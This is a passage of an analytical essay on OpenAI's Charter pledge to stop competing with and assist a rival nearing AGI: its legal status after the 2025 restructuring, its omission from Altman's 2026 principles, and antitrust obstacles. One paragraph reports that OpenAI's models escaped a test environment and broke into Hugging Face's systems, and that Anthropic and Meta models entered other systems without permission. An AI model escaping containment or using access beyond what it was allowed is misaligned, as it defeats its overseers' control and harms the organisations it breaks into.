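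Soares said of the clause that it was "really cool of y'all to have this". MIRI's leaders seem to have said nothing in public about the pledge in 2018, so this may be the clearest approval it ever received from a prominent AI-risk critic. But he explained that he praised such statements in the hope that OpenAI would come to live by them, and that for now the company looked "on track to get everyone killed". In his view, only its actions would matter in the end.

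Soares could also compare the draft with the final essay to see how Altman dealt with objections. He concluded that Altman had deleted or reworded sentences to make the text acceptable to people with other views, sometimes including Soares, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the important disagreements. Altman did make at least one substantive addition. Soares had complained that work on making AI more capable was running far ahead of work on controlling it, and the final essay adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. OpenAI did not say by how much, or what it would give up to achieve this.

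### The charge that the Charter was a smokescreen

In an April 2025 declaration in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, called the Charter a "smokescreen" that attracted idealistic staff while providing no real check on the company.

Sutskever's email about recruitment and Brockman's email about the moral high ground fit the first half of this charge, but a promise can help a company hire people and still be sincere. The second half is easier to defend, because OpenAI never said who would decide whether the pledge applied. But by April 2025 nobody had shown that the pledge's conditions had been met, so there was no proof that OpenAI had broken it. Markov's new employer was one of the rivals most likely to benefit from the pledge, though he was describing what he had seen at OpenAI.

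Markov was one of twelve former employees who asked the court to consider a brief against OpenAI's plan to free its business from the non-profit's control. They argued that a company run for profit would have little reason to honour the stop-and-assist pledge. This seems to conflict with Markov's declaration, because losing the pledge would matter little if it had never restrained anyone. The two positions are consistent if the Charter was weak because OpenAI's leaders ignored it. A non-profit board or a court might then still have made them take it seriously, but only while the non-profit was in charge.

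The judge refused to admit the brief, so the court never weighed these claims. OpenAI does not seem to have answered the point about the pledge. In a letter to California's attorney general the following month, OpenAI (2025) answered its critics more generally, saying that the non-profit's board had decided to keep control of the business after all. The business would become a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for its shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose.

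### How two attorneys general preserved the pledge

Under OpenAI's original plan of December 2024, the non-profit would have become a minority shareholder that gave money to causes such as health care and education. OpenAI did not say whether the new company would keep the Charter, and a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the plan assumed it would not. They describe what happened next in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

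To restructure, OpenAI needed the agreement of Delaware, where its non-profit was incorporated, and California, where it was headquartered, because state attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. In late October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments, one of which concerns the Charter.

California and Delaware worded OpenAI's commitment to the Charter differently. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The only clear commitment in that sentence is to publish the Charter. Delaware's version is stronger. According to Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, the company's mission will include "using the principles" in the Charter. A lawyer in the Delaware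 attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

It was an odd concession, since OpenAI only agreed to keep a promise it had already made. But the attorneys general obtained it after objections from outsiders, including people worried about catastrophic AI, and it could prove expensive. Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the statement, had been a commercial litigator before he founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which spent a year sending the two offices submissions about OpenAI.

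### Who could enforce it

Whitmer discussed the outcome in November 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that focuses on AI risk. According to the episode's summary, the stop-and-assist commitment "remains binding". Whitmer himself was more careful. He was pleased that the attorneys general had mentioned the Charter, which was more than he had expected, but he wished they had put it in the new company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain wrote that the pledge would have to be in that certificate to bind the company legally, and it is not.

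OpenAI therefore owes the commitment to the two attorneys general. California's attorney general could sue in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware's could sue OpenAI for breaking the conditions, or sue the non-profit's directors for neglecting their duty to its mission. Whitmer thought shareholders might also bring a case on the company's behalf, although he knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a public benefit corporation's purpose this way. Neither agreement gives any rights to Anthropic or Google, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help would have to persuade an attorney general to demand it.

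An attorney general could easily prove that OpenAI had taken the Charter off its website, but proving that it had failed to assist a rival would be far harder. A court would have to interpret the Charter's undefined terms and decide how close the rival was to AGI. OpenAI might also be able to weaken the text. It must give California 21 days' notice before changing the mission in the company's certificate, but the agreement does not require notice before it edits the Charter.

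The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee may be a more practical route to enforcing the pledge. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, and on safety matters the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. If the committee decided that a race had become too dangerous, it could keep OpenAI's models off the market. That would fulfill part of the pledge, but nothing in the agreement suggests that the committee could order OpenAI's engineers to assist a rival.

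Some critics doubted that the non-profit would ever use such powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But delaying a model is a much smaller sacrifice than ceasing to compete.

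The trial did not settle Markov's charge, and nobody seems to have reported any testimony there about the pledge itself. Musk, Altman and Brockman all gave evidence over three weeks, but the case centered on Musk's accusation that the other two had betrayed the founders' vision to make money. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, the judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims.

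The people who would have to carry out the pledge now have a strong financial reason not to. Nearly all the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, and the non-profit owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring. That stake was worth some $130 billion then and close to $200 billion by September 2026. The non-profit will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Much of this value would presumably disappear if OpenAI stopped competing.

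The restructuring changed the other two arrangements that Altman had praised in 2023. It removed the cap on investors' returns and left the non-profit in control of little except safety decisions and the choice of directors. Only the pledge survived intact, and it was the only one of the three that had not yet required anyone to give anything up.

### The new principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, in which he also called OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 misplaced. The five principles were democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He didn't mention the pledge or the Charter. He came closest to the pledge when he said that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts".

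| Document | How firmly OpenAI puts it | What OpenAI would do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | "We commit" | Stop competing with a rival and assist it | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | "We have a clause" | Assist others to advance safety instead of racing | Late in the development of AGI |
| *Our principles*, 2026 | "We expect" | Collaborate with governments and other developers | Until they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems |

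For someone worried about a race, the 2026 sentence has one advantage over the pledge, because it could apply whoever is ahead. Altman wrote that the problems should be solved "before proceeding further with our work", which suggests OpenAI might pause even if it were leading. Under the pledge, only OpenAI stops, and the leader carries on. But Altman predicted such periods without promising them, and he left OpenAI free to resume competing afterwards.

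Altman's first principle, to resist letting AI "consolidate power in the hands of the few", makes the omission easier to understand. Helping the leading laboratory reach AGI first would do nearly the opposite. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and highlighted his wish to give everybody access to AI. Altman had returned to the view he gave Steven Levy in 2015, that AI is safest when many people have it.

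Critics also still objected to sharing access to AGI widely. When Altman's 2023 draft called for this, Soares replied that sharing access during the early, dangerous period sounded like "a nuclear bomb in every household". He agreed with sharing the benefits, and with sharing access once that period was over. Alexander had made almost the same comparison when OpenAI was a week old.

Several writers concluded that OpenAI had dropped the pledge. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, described the principles as a revision of the Charter and noted that they omitted the language about stopping competition. *Their principles*, an essay on Substack, called the pledge a promise "to lose on purpose if losing was the safer outcome" and said it was "gone".

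The pledge was still on OpenAI's Charter page, word for word, in late June, two months after the principles appeared. In a review of how OpenAI had kept its 20 commitments, Not For Private Gain (2026) found it still there in September and marked OpenAI as compliant on that point. The writers who announced its removal had assumed that the new document replaced the old one, but Altman did not say that.

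OpenAI has nevertheless left the pledge's status unclear. The Charter page still describes the Charter as the principles the company uses to carry out its mission, and OpenAI told California the same. Yet OpenAI (2026) said in its June 2026 public policy agenda that its work "is guided by" Altman's five principles. Altman promised in April to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI could have said in one sentence that it was keeping the pledge. If it has instead dropped the pledge, it broke Altman's promise in the same document in which he made it.

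OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once included a different promise about AGI, that Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traced the history of that clause and wrote on 27 April that it appeared to have ended that day. Microsoft had money at stake and could negotiate the clause away. Nobody outside OpenAI has a similar interest in removing the pledge to assist a rival, and the attorneys general have an interest in keeping it.

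Few AI-risk critics seem to have reacted in public to the omission. The most direct response came from Whitmer and four colleagues in Not For Private Gain's September review. They noted that OpenAI had given little indication of how it viewed the pledge, and asked it to confirm that it was still committed and to describe its preparations. They did not accuse OpenAI of abandoning the pledge. They cared about it because it separates OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company. Unlike a company whose mission is to build AGI, one whose mission is to make AGI benefit everyone has not necessarily failed if someone else builds it first.

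They wanted the answer in the first annual report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission, another of the 20 commitments. The restructuring was a year old in late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the report by early December. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published that autumn, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had once worked at OpenAI, filled a vacancy on the non-profit's board on 9 September, but he does not sit on the company's board. If the non-profit's board ever has to decide whether the pledge applies, it will include at least one director who has spent much of his career on the danger the pledge was meant to reduce.

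### Whether the trigger has been met

One argument made in 2026 is that the pledge already applies and that OpenAI should yield to Anthropic or Google. The argument depends on whether either company is value-aligned and safety-conscious, close to AGI, and ahead of OpenAI.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic share OpenAI's values on paper. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared their mission statements with OpenAI's. Google DeepMind says it wants "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Such statements are easy to make, and almost any laboratory would qualify as sharing OpenAI's values if they were enough. Otherwise, OpenAI has to judge its rivals' conduct.

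The conduct of OpenAI's rivals is mixed, but OpenAI is in a poor position to criticise it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reported that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI needed a week to realise its models were responsible. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems without permission, though in less serious incidents. OpenAI could reply that no laboratory is safety-conscious enough to deserve its help. That would be consistent with the Charter, but hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

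The condition about closeness is the easiest to satisfy. The Charter's suggested test is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In an interview before September, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have a system internally by the end of 2026 that he would call AGI. If he was right, a competitor at about the same level would very probably succeed by the end of 2028. A sceptic can reply that Altman has reasons to sound confident before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and that what he would call AGI may fall short of the Charter's definition. A machine that does research better than any scientist but cannot do manual work, such as repairing a boiler, might not outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

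The same forecast undermines the claim that a rival is ahead. If OpenAI will have AGI within weeks, no rival needs help getting there first. Evidence from particular models doesn't settle who is ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. By August OpenAI thought that its own unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability it calls critical. A lead of a few months in one ability is weak evidence of who will reach AGI first, and each company can see only what the others choose to show.

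Whether the pledge applies can depend on how one reads its trigger, a "better-than-even chance of success". OpenAI might have meant the chance that the rival builds AGI at all, or the chance that it does so before OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI and one rival are level, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. The pledge then applies on the first reading but not on the second. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent, and the rival comes first in half of those cases, or 42 per cent. With three level laboratories, each one's chance of coming first falls to 31 per cent.

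Neither of two equal competitors can be more likely than not to win, however good their prospects become. On the second reading, then, the pledge applies only when a rival has a clear lead. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a race is already at its safest then, because a leader who is far ahead can take precautions and stay ahead. The pledge would do nothing in a close race, which is the kind OpenAI feared.

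The first reading avoids this problem but creates another, because by late 2026 both Anthropic and Google might meet the test. The Charter does not say what OpenAI should do if two projects qualify. Helping both equally would not lengthen either one's lead over the other. If OpenAI helped only one, it would be choosing who builds AGI, which is hard to reconcile with its promise not to "unduly concentrate power".

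The argument that OpenAI must already yield therefore holds only on the looser reading of the pledge. The case for asking OpenAI to explain itself is stronger. OpenAI said in 2018 roughly what would trigger the pledge, and by its own chief executive's forecast the time for that decision has come. It could publish its reasons for thinking neither rival qualifies, but it has not, and no one outside the company knows whether its board has discussed the question.

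### Cooperation while still competing

The laboratories came closest to acting on such fears in September 2026. Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay warning that unchecked development could end in catastrophe and calling on the industry to slow down. Altman promptly supported it. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported OpenAI's statement that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

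This resembles Altman's 2026 principle more than the Charter, because nobody had to be behind or agree to stop competing. OpenAI had also shown that it could slow down without a rival to yield to. In August it announced that it would slow training while it prepared new safeguards for Astra, but it restarted its largest training run on the 28th.

Amodei reportedly pressed for the assist clause while at OpenAI, and he now runs one of the companies it might oblige OpenAI to help, which may make the pledge harder to keep. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blamed the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards ever more powerful models. In the race model's terms, enmity between the two is high.

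Competition law has also become a more immediate obstacle. Amodei wrote that the companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's. Hua and Belfield had warned in 2021 that European regulators might treat an exchange of public pledges as an agreement.

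OpenAI made its pledge alone, so the pledge is weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a joint plan would be. But Whitmer and his colleagues asked for a public account of how OpenAI would stop competing with Anthropic, and a plaintiff's lawyer would quote such an account. OpenAI now has a legal reason to say little about the pledge, whether or not it intends to keep it.
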